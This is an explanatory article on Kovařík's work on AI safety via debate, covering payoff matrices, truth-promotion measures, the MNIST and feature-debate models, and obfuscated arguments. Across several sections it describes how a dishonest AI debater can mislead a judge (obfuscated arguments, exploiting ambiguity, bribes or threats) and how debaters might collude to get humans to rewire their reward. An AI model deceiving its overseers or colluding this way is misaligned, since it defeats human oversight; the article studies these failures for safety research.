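# Kovařík's "AI Safety Debate and Its Applications": specifying, testing and using debates between AI systems

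## The 2019 post and the debate game it defines

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. When people cannot write a goal as a formula, they usually train a system by showing it what to do or by scoring what it did. Scoring works for a simulated robot's backflip, which is hard to define but easy to recognise. It fails when an answer is too complicated for the person to follow, or has a flaw the person would not spot. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI system look for the flaws. Two systems receive the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each system tries only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder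 to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues leave for experiments to test.

In 2019 Vojtěch Kovařík published a post called "AI Safety Debate and Its Applications" on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people want. The post explains debate using the choice of a holiday destination. Suppose a system recommends Alaska. To judge that answer alone, a person would have to find out how far away Alaska is, what it costs, how warm it gets and what its beaches are like. They would then have to turn all this into a score, though nobody knows how many points out of ten to deduct for cold weather. Comparing Alaska with Bali is easier. The person can tell that Bali's beaches are better without scoring either place, and the debaters can skip the local language if it doesn't matter. In the longer version of the example that Irving and colleagues give,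 the system defending Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and its opponent answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening one statement earlier would have reached the opposite verdict, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. It can still be short, because it follows a single line of dispute and ignores everything else that could be said about the two places.

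The post came out of the third AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams take on a research project. Kovařík did all of the experiments and some of the theory there with Anna Gajdova, David Lindner, Lukas Finnveden and Rajashree Agrawal. The rest of the theory dates from Kovařík's stay at the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Kovařík's forum profile, under the name VojtaKovarik, gives a background in mathematics and games of imperfect information, and the post accordingly treats debate as a game that has to be specified before it can be studied. Later the same year, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) turned the specification into formal definitions.

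### Three open problems

Kovařík's post divides what was unknown about debate into three problems. One is defining what a debate is, which requires rules precise enough for a programmer to implement and a procedure for getting useful answers from the game. Irving and colleagues had given some examples of rules. Most of the post's theory addresses this problem.

Another problem is whether truth wins. A debater who plays to win picks the most convincing answer and then makes the most convincing arguments for it, and neither the answer nor the arguments have to be true. Kovařík contrasts mathematical proof, where persuasion follows the truth closely, with political debate, where it hardly does, so a designer needs to know which features of the setting make the difference. On this problem, the post could draw on a small experiment with images by Irving and colleagues, which the camp team repeated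 and extended, and on a theorem about perfect debaters and a judge who can only do quick computations. With such debaters, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

The last problem is competitiveness. If debate costs much more than other ways of getting answers, developers have an economic reason not to use it. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the original paper, acknowledges that agents trained to debate use more computation than agents trained to answer directly. The post's only counterargument is an analogy to AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against itself. If each game counts as an argument over whose strategy is better, AlphaZero in effect learned from debates. This is some evidence, though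 most questions lack an undisputed scoring rule like Go's.

The post sets aside the difficulty of holding the debate in natural language. It also sets aside the possibility that a debater hacks the human judge, so its framework describes a judge whom the debaters can influence only through their arguments. Both omissions are large. Irving and colleagues eventually wanted debates in natural language, and Kovařík and Carey later described a debater that finds a "bug" in the judge, or resorts to bribes and threats, which work as long as the judge believes them.

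### Choosing an answer and arguing for it

Under Irving and colleagues' rules, the same two agents state answers and then defend them. Kovařík's main change is to treat these as separate tasks. The later paper calls them the answering phase, in which each debater chooses an answer, and the argumentation phase, in which the debaters exchange arguments about the two answers. An "argument" here is any statement made after the answers.

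Part of the reason is practical, since finding a good answer and defending one take different skills, and different systems might do them. Someone who already has an answer, say from an AI system they don't trust, can hold a debate about it without an answering phase. Conversely, Irving and colleagues point out that once a system trained by debate is in use, it can stop after stating its answer, because the arguing has already served its purpose in training. Separating the two tasks let Kovařík describe three uses for debate games: checking answers, training a model, and rewarding AI systems for useful answers.

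The other reason is mathematical and requires some game theory. A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds, because an opponent could exploit a player who favoured rock by playing paper more often. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but a given player's average payoff is the same in all of them. Game theorists call this payoff the value of the game.

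Once the question, the facts and the two answers are fixed, the rest of the debate is a zero-sum game in which the debaters take turns and see everything, as in chess. Such a game has a value, so a debater who expects both sides to argue as well as possible can work out in advance the payoff from defending Alaska against Bali, or Bali against Hawaii. Kovařík and Carey show that the answering phase then reduces to a table, with one debater's possible answers as rows, the other's as columns, and the value of the argument that would follow in each cell. If a coin toss decides who argues first, neither position has an advantage, and swapping the two answers flips the sign of the payoff. An analyst who has these values can study which answer to defend without modelling the arguments. The post calls a debate truth-promoting when optimal debaters choose the true answer.

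### The parts and steps of a debate game

Kovařík and Carey begin with the debate environment, which is whatever a designer generally cannot change. It contains a set of possible worlds and the probability of each, the questions someone might ask, and the answers someone might give. A function τ measures how far an answer lies from the truth in a given world. For a question with one right answer, τ can be 0 for that answer and 1 for all others; for "Which restaurant should I go to?" it might measure how dissatisfied the diner would be. τ is for analysing the debate, and the judge has no access to it. The judge has a set of experiments, which are checks that narrow down which world is the actual one. Comparing two menus is one such experiment, cheaper than eating at both restaurants but possibly less reliable.

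The designer controls the rest, starting with the question and its legal answers. Allowing only "yes" and "no" keeps the debate simple but may exclude the best answer. Irving and colleagues want debaters to be able to answer that a question is too hard, but to win with that answer only if they can defend it against an opponent.

The communication language, which can be anything from English to strings of zeros and ones, determines what debaters can claim and whether they can lie. A debater who can only reveal pixels of an image cannot misreport them, but also cannot say "this brown patch is the dog's ear". Kovařík and Carey suspect that such high-level claims are critical to the success of debate, because each claim commits the debater to something, and a debater describing a real dog can keep its claims consistent more easily than one who is making the dog up.

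A protocol lists the arguments that a debater may make next, given the dialogue so far, and can keep debaters from repeating themselves. A program can block repeated text, but it takes a judge to recognize an old argument in new words. The termination condition limits how much evidence the judge hears by ending the dialogue after a set number of rounds, or when the judge finds that the debaters are no longer saying anything relevant. After the dialogue, an experiment-selection policy picks the single check that the judge will run, so a debater risks little by lying about something this check will never test.

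Finally, the designer sets the rewards, which determine what the debaters try to achieve. Each reward is a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the dialogue and the result of the experiment. If both debaters earned a reward whenever both answers looked good, each would have a reason to keep quiet about the other's mistakes, and the zero-sum rule removes that reason.

With all this in place, a debate runs as follows:

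1. Chance picks a world, and both debaters see it along with the question.
2. The debaters choose their answers at the same time.
3. They take turns making arguments that the protocol allows, until the termination condition holds.
4. The judge runs one experiment, which the finished dialogue determines.
5. Each debater receives a reward, and the two rewards add up to zero.
6. The answer of the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome, with a random choice in case of a tie.
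7. The distance between the outcome and the truth, as τ measures it, is the debate error.

In the post, the agents state their answers independently, then take turns making arguments about the question, the pair of answers or anything said so far. Once the arguments are low-level enough, they go to the judge, whose output determines the winner and the rewards, which are zero-sum and between −1 and 1. The later paper adds the worlds with their probabilities, the function τ, the experiments and the debate error.

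Unusually, Kovařík and Carey do not make the judge a third player with aims and strategies. Changing the judge changes the legal answers, the protocol, the termination condition, the choice of experiment and the rewards, but not the environment or the language. This keeps the game to two players but captures little of how a human judge thinks. The assumption in step 1 that debaters know everything about the world is strong. It suits a question about an image better than one about restaurants, where the debaters would have to know the diner's tastes. Kovařík and Carey allow for an extension in which each debater has only partial information.

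### The MNIST debate

MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, white on black. In the experiment of Irving and colleagues, two debaters see an image and the judge does not. One debater must name the true digit, and the other must lie and name a different one. They then take turns revealing one nonzero (not black) pixel each, up to a total of four or six. The judge is a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random nonzero pixels. It gives each of the ten digits a score, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins, even if a digit neither debater named scores higher still. The judge stays fixed because training it alongside the debaters would require someone to know the right answers during the game, and debate is meant to work without that knowledge.

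These rules fill the slots of the formal definition:

| Slot | Set by | In the MNIST debate |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds and probabilities | Environment | The images, each equally likely |
| Questions | Environment | "Which digit is this?" |
| Answers | Environment | 0 to 9 |
| Distance from the truth (τ) | Environment | 0 for the right digit, 1 for any other |
| Experiments | Environment | Reading the brightness of a few pixels |
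| Legal answers | Designer | The true digit for the honest debater, any of the other nine for the liar |
| Language | Designer | Pixel positions |
| Protocol | Designer | One nonzero pixel per turn, not yet revealed |
| Termination condition | Designer | Four or six pixels in total |
| Choice of experiment | Designer | Read the pixels that the debaters named |
| Rewards | Designer | 1 for the digit with the higher score, −1 for the other |

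Two rows don't quite fit Kovařík and Carey's definition, which lets the legal answers and the protocol depend on the question but not on the world. In these rows, both depend on what is in the image. Irving and colleagues avoid the problem by counting the hidden image as part of the question.

In an example game from OpenAI, the image shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which 5s and 6s share. The honest debater answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s are blank. After six pixels the judge scores 5 above 6, so the outcome is 5 and the debate error is 0. The protocol allows debaters to reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest debater cannot refute the claim "8" by pointing to a black spot where an 8 would be white.

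Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar does not commit to a digit. The judge picks the digit with the highest of all ten scores, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong. In Kovařík's terms, the liar skips the answering phase and can choose a lie after seeing which pixels the honest debater reveals. The liar still had a free choice of lie in the version with commitment, because Irving and colleagues played nine games per image, one for each wrong digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if the liar won any of them.

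The game's definition doesn't specify how well the debaters play. In this experiment, both used Monte Carlo tree search, which tried 10,000 possible continuations before each move, and both could consult the judge's network while searching. They came close to ideal arguers, but their roles were assigned in advance, so they could not choose whether to be honest or lie. Irving and colleagues reason that if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and agents trained to play optimally would adopt it on their own.

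## How to tell whether a debate favours the true answer

A debater that is free to choose its answer will defend the true one only if no other answer earns it a higher reward. Kovařík checks whether this holds by solving the answering phase as a game.

### From debates to a payoff matrix

Start with a question that has a finite list of possible answers, exactly one of them true. If the first debater defends A₁ and the second defends A₂, the first debater's expected reward is

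v(A₁, A₂) = E_π[u₁ | A₁, A₂]

where u₁ is the first debater's reward and π stands for the way both sides argue. These numbers fill the table of answers, which the post calls the payoff matrix M. Kovařík and Carey assume optimal arguing, but the post allows any π, so weak and strong debaters may produce different matrices for the same question.

If a coin toss decides who goes first, each cell is the negative of its mirror image, so the diagonal is 0. A 0 elsewhere is a tie, which can mean that the judge cannot decide between the two answers, or that whoever argues last wins, so each side wins one of the two orders. MNIST debates should produce some ties of the latter kind, since Irving and colleagues point out that the rules favour the player who moves second.

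Games with this symmetry are easy to check by hand. Neither player can have an advantage, so the value of the game is 0 (Brandl 2016, *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*). A debater may also use a mixed strategy, choosing among several answers at random with fixed probabilities. A mixed strategy is an equilibrium strategy exactly when its average payoff is at least 0 against every single answer.

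### Why counting wins is not enough

The post's first attempt at a measure is the truth-win probability, the chance that the true answer wins or ties against a randomly drawn alternative A′:

twp(Q) = Pr[u₁ ≥ 0 | A₁ = A_true, A₂ = A′]

Suppose the image shows a 5. The debater defending 5 beats eight of the nine wrong digits, but 8 beats every other digit, including 5. (Irving and colleagues did find it particularly easy to convince their judge that a 5 was an 8.) Although the twp is high, at 8/9, two debaters who want to win will both choose 8, and the debate will return the wrong digit every time.

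Adding ninety absurd answers that lose to the true answer, 5, would raise the twp to 98/99 without changing what the debaters do. The post mentions this sensitivity to the list of answers, but its main objection is that twp measures only how often the true answer wins. Some wrong answer may win more debates than the truth even when the twp is 99.9%, and the truth may win more than every wrong answer when the twp is only 51%.

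### Solving for the debaters' choice

The post therefore looks at the equilibria of M. In exact terms, a debate is truth-promoting if the only Nash equilibrium is for both debaters to pick the true answer every time. Irving and colleagues had expressed a similar hope, that both agents would try to tell the truth in all equilibria. For debates that fall short, the post defines the truth-promotion likelihood:

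tpl(Q) = E[σ*(A_true)], with σ* drawn uniformly from the equilibrium strategies

Here σ*(A_true) is the probability that the strategy σ* assigns to the true answer. Kovařík conjectures that most reasonable applications of debate will succeed if and only if this number is high. In the example with the 5, the only equilibrium strategy is "always 8", so the tpl is 0.

For less extreme cases, return to the holiday and suppose that Alaska is the right answer. Alaska beats Bali, Bali beats Hawaii, and x is the reward for defending Alaska against Hawaii:

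| | Alaska (true) | Hawaii | Bali |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alaska (true)** | 0 | x | 1 |
| **Hawaii** | −x | 0 | −1 |
| **Bali** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If x is −1, Hawaii beats Alaska and the three answers form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The only equilibrium is to choose each destination a third of the time, so the tpl is 1/3 and the debate is little better than choosing a destination at random.

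If x is 0, the judge cannot separate Alaska from Hawaii. A mix that contains any Bali loses on average to "always Alaska", so an equilibrium strategy contains only Alaska and Hawaii. Against Bali, such a mix scores its weight on Alaska minus its weight on Hawaii. In equilibrium this score cannot be negative, so the equilibrium strategies are the mixes with at least half their weight on Alaska. The weight on the truth can lie anywhere between 1/2 and 1, and its average is 3/4, which is the tpl. A competent debater can defend Hawaii even though Bali beats it, because an opponent who switched to Bali would face Alaska at least as often as Hawaii.

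The uniform draw is a convention, because the game itself doesn't determine how likely each equilibrium is. A particular training method might always reach "always Alaska", or always reach the even mix. A tpl of 3/4 is therefore less informative when it averages over many equilibria than when it describes a single one.

A single strong wrong answer can greatly limit the tpl. If a wrong answer beats the truth by a margin m, it gains m whenever it meets the truth and loses at most 1 otherwise. Its expected payoff can't be positive in equilibrium, so debaters choose the truth with probability at most 1/(1 + m). When the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, one wrong answer that reliably beats the truth keeps the tpl at or below 1/2, however many other answers the truth defeats.

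### Two corrections to the post's footnotes

In a debate with finitely many answers and symmetric rules, the true answer cannot be the only equilibrium if it ties with a wrong answer. According to a footnote in the post, it could be, provided that some other answer beats the wrong one. The holiday matrix with x = 0 meets that condition, since Alaska ties with Hawaii and Bali beats Hawaii, but "always Alaska" is not the only equilibrium there.

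To see why, suppose that "always the truth" is an equilibrium, and collect all the wrong answers that tie with the truth. Among themselves they form a smaller symmetric game, which has an optimal mix of its own. Now move a little weight from the truth to that mix:

- Against the truth, the new strategy earns 0, because everything in it ties with the truth.
- Against the answers that tie with the truth, it earns at least 0, because the added mix is optimal among them.
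- Against every other answer, the truth wins by some margin, and a small enough dose of the mix cannot use that margin up.

The new strategy is therefore a second equilibrium strategy. Brandl proves more generally that, in any finite zero-sum game, the equilibrium is not unique if an answer that a player never uses would do as well as the ones it uses.

The footnote can still be right when there are infinitely many answers. Suppose Bali is replaced by an infinite series of destinations that tie with one another and each beat Hawaii by 1. Alaska beats the first by 1/2, the second by 1/3, the third by 1/4 and so on. If a debater puts any weight on Hawaii, however little, some destination far enough down the series will beat that strategy on average. "Always Alaska" is then the only equilibrium, even though Alaska ties with Hawaii.

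For a finite list, though, a debate is truth-promoting exactly when the truth beats every rival. The post suggested this as a stronger property that a designer might also require, but the two are equivalent. A designer therefore only has to test the true answer against each rival, which for ten digits means nine pairs of answers instead of 45. If the truth fails the test, the designer can find which false answers can appear in an equilibrium by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The program, from Brandt and Fischer's *On the Hardness and Existence of Quasi-Strict Equilibria*, returns one equilibrium strategy containing every answer that appears in any equilibrium.

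Another footnote computes the tpl from the "center" of the set of equilibrium strategies, which it describes as a simplex (a line segment, a triangle, or their higher-dimensional counterpart). The set is always a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, but it can have more corners than a simplex. The right centre is therefore the centroid, the shape's balance point, which can differ from the average of its corners. Suppose the truth ties with two wrong answers, A and B, which also tie with each other. A loses to another answer that the truth beats and B ties with, and B loses to another that the truth beats and A ties with. The equilibrium strategies then form a quadrilateral. Averaging its four corners gives the truth a weight of 7/12, but averaging over the whole area gives the correct tpl, 11/18.

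### Scoring the distance from the truth

The tpl treats all wrong answers alike. Kovařík and Carey's later measure instead uses the debate error, which is the distance τ between the winning answer and the truth. They call a debate ε-truth promoting if the error is at most ε in every possible world, under every equilibrium, and after every dialogue that equilibrium can produce. A debate is ε-truth promoting in expectation if, under every equilibrium, the average error over worlds and dialogues is at most ε. When ε is 0, they call the debate truth-promoting.

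The table applies both versions to the examples, with τ set to 0 for the right answer and 1 for any other. Each row covers a single image or traveller, and a tied debate is equally likely to return either answer.

| Debate | twp | tpl | Smallest ε, worst case | Smallest ε, in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 beats every digit | 8/9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cycle (x = −1) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Tie with Hawaii (x = 0) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
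| Truth beats every rival | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the tied case, the tpl averages over the equilibria, while the later measure uses the worst one, in which both debaters defend Hawaii half the time. Using the worst equilibrium is more cautious when nobody knows which one the debaters will reach.

The later measure gives less weight to errors that hardly matter. A judge may well fail to tell whether Alaska or Hawaii is the better answer, because the traveller would enjoy them almost equally. If τ for Hawaii is 0.1, the debate is 0.1-truth promoting even in the worst case, though its tpl is still 3/4. The measure also works when there are several correct answers. Two wordings of the truth would tie, so neither could be the only equilibrium, but both have an error of 0. When the answer is a number, as in feature debate, Kovařík and Carey's toy model, debaters may come close every time without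 ever giving the exact value.

Researchers designing debate protocols have recently had to choose between average and worst-case guarantees too. For problems that break down into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way, the prover-estimator debate protocol ensures honesty on average over a distribution of questions, so debaters may still lie on a small fraction of them. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a protocol for the same problems that makes honesty a dominant strategy on each individual question, meaning that a debater does best by being honest whatever the opponent does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that some reply defeats each dishonest strategy, and that reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways.

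### What is hard to measure

The post reports how often an honest player wins MNIST debates, but warns that these win rates do not estimate the tpl. The figures follow Irving and colleagues' scoring, in which an honest player facing committed liars wins an image only by beating all nine lies about it. The post averages the win rates for going first and going second. If the last player to move always won, the honest player would win every image when going second and none when going first, for an average of 50%. But every cell of the matrix would be 0, every mix of digits would be an equilibrium strategy, and the tpl would be 1/10. The win rate can also be too low, because an image on which the true digit is part of a three-way cycle counts as a loss, though its tpl may be 1/3.

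The post kept the older scoring because it let readers compare the results and because measuring the tpl rigorously takes more computation. A full matrix for ten digits needs 45 pairs in both orders, or 90 debates per image, against 18 for the true digit and its nine rivals. If the true digit wins all 18, the tpl is 1 and the other 72 debates are unnecessary.

A harder problem is that the tpl can jump when a cell barely changes. In the holiday matrix, the tpl is 3/4 if x is exactly 0. If Alaska beats Hawaii by 0.01, Alaska beats every rival and the tpl is 1. If Alaska loses by 0.01, the answers form a cycle again and the tpl drops to just under 1/2. Estimates from a search algorithm that plays partly at random will often be off by more than 0.01. A careful tester would report the range of tpl values that fit the data, or use the average debate error instead if near-ties tend to involve answers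 of similar quality.

When answers are in natural language, the matrix is too large to write down, since an answer made of n binary choices gives 2ⁿ rows. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen et al., 2023) shows that players can still learn to play such games well if they can call on a procedure that finds a good reply to the opponent's past play, with some random noise added to the payoffs. In a zero-sum game, their average play then approaches an equilibrium. However, this finds only one equilibrium, and the tpl depends on all of them.

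The matrix also assumes that the debaters know what will convince the judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) model debaters who must learn this one verdict at a time. For any constant d, they construct problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes when the judge is always right, but k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. So even if the truth wins in equilibrium, a few wrong verdicts during training can lead to several times as many wrong answers.

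Results for two debaters need not carry over to larger groups either. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses a question with two possible answers, where the truth is slightly easier to support and the debaters slightly prefer the human to be wrong. In equilibrium, an even number of debaters all defend the truth, while an odd number all defend the falsehood. An even group can split equally, in which case the truth's small advantage decides the outcome, but in an odd group the majority always wins.

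Finally, computing a tpl requires someone to know which row of the matrix is the true one. This is easy with labelled digits, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. Irving and colleagues get around this by hiding information from the judge, so that the experimenters can answer the test questions and the judge cannot. The debaters in such a test have more information than the judge, whereas in the intended use they would also be better at reasoning.

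## When the true answer loses, and what has been tried against it

To find out when the most convincing answer is false, Kovařík and Carey built a model called feature debate that is simple enough to solve by hand. A world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and a question asks for the value of a function f of those features. In a yes/no question, 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. Each debater answers with a number, then they take turns making N arguments each, and each argument reveals one feature. The model leaves out lies about features, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it.

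The judge starts with the correct probability of every possible world and updates it on each revealed feature. The judge's final belief, f̂, is the average of f over the worlds that are still possible. The first debater's reward is

u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

where a₁ and a₂ are the two answers, so the answer closer to f̂ wins. This judge has one weakness, which is to treat the revealed features as if chance had picked them. The judge therefore learns nothing from what a debater leaves out.

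If f depends on at most N features, the truth wins, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, so f̂ equals the true value whatever the opponent does. With N + 1 relevant features, this guarantee disappears, and the error can be as large as 1. In recent experiments with language models, longer debates also reduced the over-fitting caused by optimising against a judge, according to *debate with self play best of n optimization*.

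### Questions that the judge gets wrong

Suppose a bridge is safe only if it passes five checks, and the judge thinks each check is equally likely to pass or fail. The bridge passes all five, so the true answer is 1. Each debater has two arguments. The honest debater reveals two passes, which raises the judge's belief that the bridge is safe from 1/32 to 1/8. The opponent uses both arguments on irrelevant features, so the belief stays at 1/8. A debater who answered 1 would lose to one who answered 0 by a margin of 3/4, because 0 is closer to 1/8. Optimal debaters both answer 1/8.

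Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs more arguments than the other. Here, it takes five arguments to prove the bridge safe and one to prove it unsafe. If the bridge fails a check, the opponent reveals it and the judge is right. The error of 7/8 therefore occurs only in the one world out of 32 where the bridge passes all five checks, and the average error is below 0.03. A judge who considered what the opponent left out would avoid even this error, since the opponent would surely have mentioned a failed check.

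For other questions, debate gives a wrong answer in every world. One example is whether the number of passes among three checks is odd, when each debater again has two arguments. As long as one check is unknown, odd and even are equally likely, so the judge stays at 1/2. A debater who answers 1/2 can keep the judge there by revealing no checks, because the other debater can reveal only two. The true answer is 0 or 1, so the error is always 1/2. With a third argument each, the debate would return the truth.

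The same kind of question can make the judge swing from one confident belief to the opposite one. Suppose there are five checks, each with a 1% chance of passing, and the bridge passes all of them. After each pass, the judge assumes that no more are coming and switches between believing the number of passes is odd and believing it is even. With two arguments each, the debater who speaks last decides the outcome. The judge's belief that the number is odd ends at 0.96 if the last speaker wants it high, and at 0.03 if the last speaker wants it low. If the judge's probabilities are correct, such a bridge turns up only once in ten billion. Kovařík and Carey warn that these swings could become normal with a judge whose starting probabilities are wrong.

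A third kind of failure comes from distracting evidence. For example, a very rare crack might make a bridge unsafe unless the bridge also has an equally rare reinforcement. At first, the judge can ignore both. If the bridge has both, the dishonest debater can reveal the crack, and the judge's belief that the bridge is safe drops to almost nothing. The honest debater must then explain the reinforcement. If that takes k arguments, answering a single misleading point uses up k rounds, and the opponent may have more cracks to reveal. The passport objection in the holiday example works the same way, because it is true and looks decisive, and answering it takes time.

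### What speaking last reveals

Since the judge's final belief can swing depending on which side speaks last, one possible test is to hold the same debate twice, with the speaking order reversed, and compare the results. This doesn't require knowing the true answer. In feature debate, the optimal answers are exactly those between the judge's two possible final beliefs. If these beliefs are a distance δ apart, the truth is at least δ/2 from one of them, so some optimal answer is wrong by at least that much. In the example with five unlikely checks, δ is 0.93.

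A large gain from speaking last is a reason to distrust the debate, but a small gain is no evidence that the debate works. In the bridge question with five even chances and the question about three checks, the order of speaking makes no difference, yet the errors are 7/8 and 1/2. Human judges also complicate the test, because the first speaker may benefit from framing the question.

### Where short debates come close

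For some questions, the judge doesn't need to see every relevant feature. One favourable case is when the pieces of evidence are independent, like the pros and cons a buyer weighs when choosing a car. Each argument then multiplies the odds of "yes" by a fixed factor, whatever else the judge has heard. Both debaters present their strongest arguments, the order of speaking doesn't matter, and there is a single optimal answer.

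The debate can still reach the wrong answer if one side has a few strong arguments and the other has many moderate ones. Suppose the odds start even, one side's two arguments multiply them by 8 and by 2, and the other side's two arguments each divide them by 4. All four arguments together leave the odds even, so the true answer is 1/2. If each side can make only one argument, the judge hears the one that multiplies the odds by 8 and one that divides them by 4. The odds are then 2 to 1, so the judge answers 2/3.

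If the debaters present their strongest arguments first, the judge can work out how large this error could be without knowing the truth, because no unheard argument is stronger than the last one from the same side. Suppose the last argument on each side changed the odds by 5%, and at most ten relevant features remain. The odds can then move by a factor of at most 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, in either direction. A judge who ends at 80% therefore knows the true answer lies between 71% and 87%.

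The other favourable case limits how much each feature can matter. Let the first feature change the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, the third by at most L/8 and so on, and let each argument reveal one binary digit of a feature. A debater can reveal n digits of the first feature, n − 1 of the second, and so on down to one digit of the nth, which takes n(n + 1)/2 rounds. What remains unknown about each of these n features can change the answer by at most L/2ⁿ⁺¹, and all later features together by at most L/2ⁿ. The error is therefore at most

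L(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹

which is about 0.19L after ten rounds and less than 0.006L after 55. This is the bound in Kovařík and Carey's appendix. Their main text gives a simpler one, L/2 to the power of √N rounded down, which does not follow from that proof for small N. For one round it promises an error of at most L/2, while the proof gives 3L/4.

### Why Kovařík wants the rewards to stay zero-sum

All of these results assume that one debater's gain is the other's loss. In 2020, Kovařík argued in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* that changing this would very likely break debate as a way of finding flaws in an AI system's answers. A designer might want to change it, for example by penalising both debaters for an inconclusive debate, because people usually have more productive discussions when they share some of the credit or blame.

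In Kovařík's example, a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. To fill in the remaining numbers, suppose the debater wins 50% of the time if it stays silent and 55% if it speaks up and the judge follows. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If confusion counts as a draw, speaking up is worth 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09 on average, against 0 for silence. If both debaters lose whenever the judge is confused, speaking up is worth 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01, so the debater does better by staying silent.

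Commenters objected that the rules of a debate don't guarantee that the debaters will have opposed goals. "Winning the debate" has to correspond to something physical, such as a button press or a voltage in a wire, and training may teach the two systems to want different things that only coincided during training. They could then cooperate to persuade the human to rewire the machine in a way that satisfies both. Even debaters with exactly opposite goals can cooperate if their beliefs differ. Kovařík gives the example of a piece of food that one party thinks is chocolate and the other thinks is poison. Both are happy for the first party to eat it.

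Kovařík replied by separating three problems:

- making sure that the agents only want the human to select them, and use only words to achieve this
- making sure that they do it by arguing for their own answers, without colluding
- making sure that the arguments lead to safe and useful answers

The first problem arises with any advanced AI system, and Kovařík thinks it is a mistake to rely on the other debater to solve it. The argument for zero-sum rewards concerns the second problem. Using two copies of the same system would remove most differences in belief, though Kovařík concedes that some false claims may still be easier to defend than to attack. In the reply, Kovařík treats zero-sum rewards as necessary to the design and leaves the commenters' main worry to other research.

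Lechner and colleagues later constructed a learning problem in which opposed debaters can give wrong answers half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake in total. This result may not apply to Kovařík's debaters, who seek only to maximise their reward and would cooperate only to increase it, because the cooperating debaters in Lechner's problem share the goal of finding the true answer.

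### Arguments too large for either debater

In feature debate, both debaters know everything and only the judge's patience is limited. In debates between people, the debaters' knowledge is limited too. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 in which one person defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and another defended a wrong one. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

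In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often dodge questions and steer the discussion away from weak points. The researchers then made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before. This exposed how debaters could exploit ambiguity. A debater might say that "the iceberg" displaces more water, then decide later whether the phrase includes the air bubble, depending on which part of the argument was attacked. To address this, the researchers added cross-examination, which let a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent that didn't know how the debate continued. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could play the copy.

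The structured debates also relied on an inference that the judge in feature debate fails to make, namely that an argument is probably sound if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it. This inference works when the opponent would know of any flaw. A dishonest debater can exploit it by making an argument so large that neither side knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*.

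Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a large number known not to be prime, although nobody can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried about the physics puzzles, because they could build obfuscated arguments for every puzzle they studied and saw no way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones.

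They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. A debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. Each can be split again in the same way, giving four statements, of which still only one is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, and an opponent who picks one to challenge has about a one in a thousand chance of finding the false one. An honest argument may be just as long and depend just as much on every step, so the judge cannot simply reject arguments with this structure.

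Writing out and checking every step would expose the flaw, but this often isn't feasible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a short piece of reasoning by an AI system can become far too long when broken into steps simple enough for a human to judge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to search, or so robust that they are wrong only if they contain many flaws.

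### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea of robustness into a protocol. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches something a human can judge.

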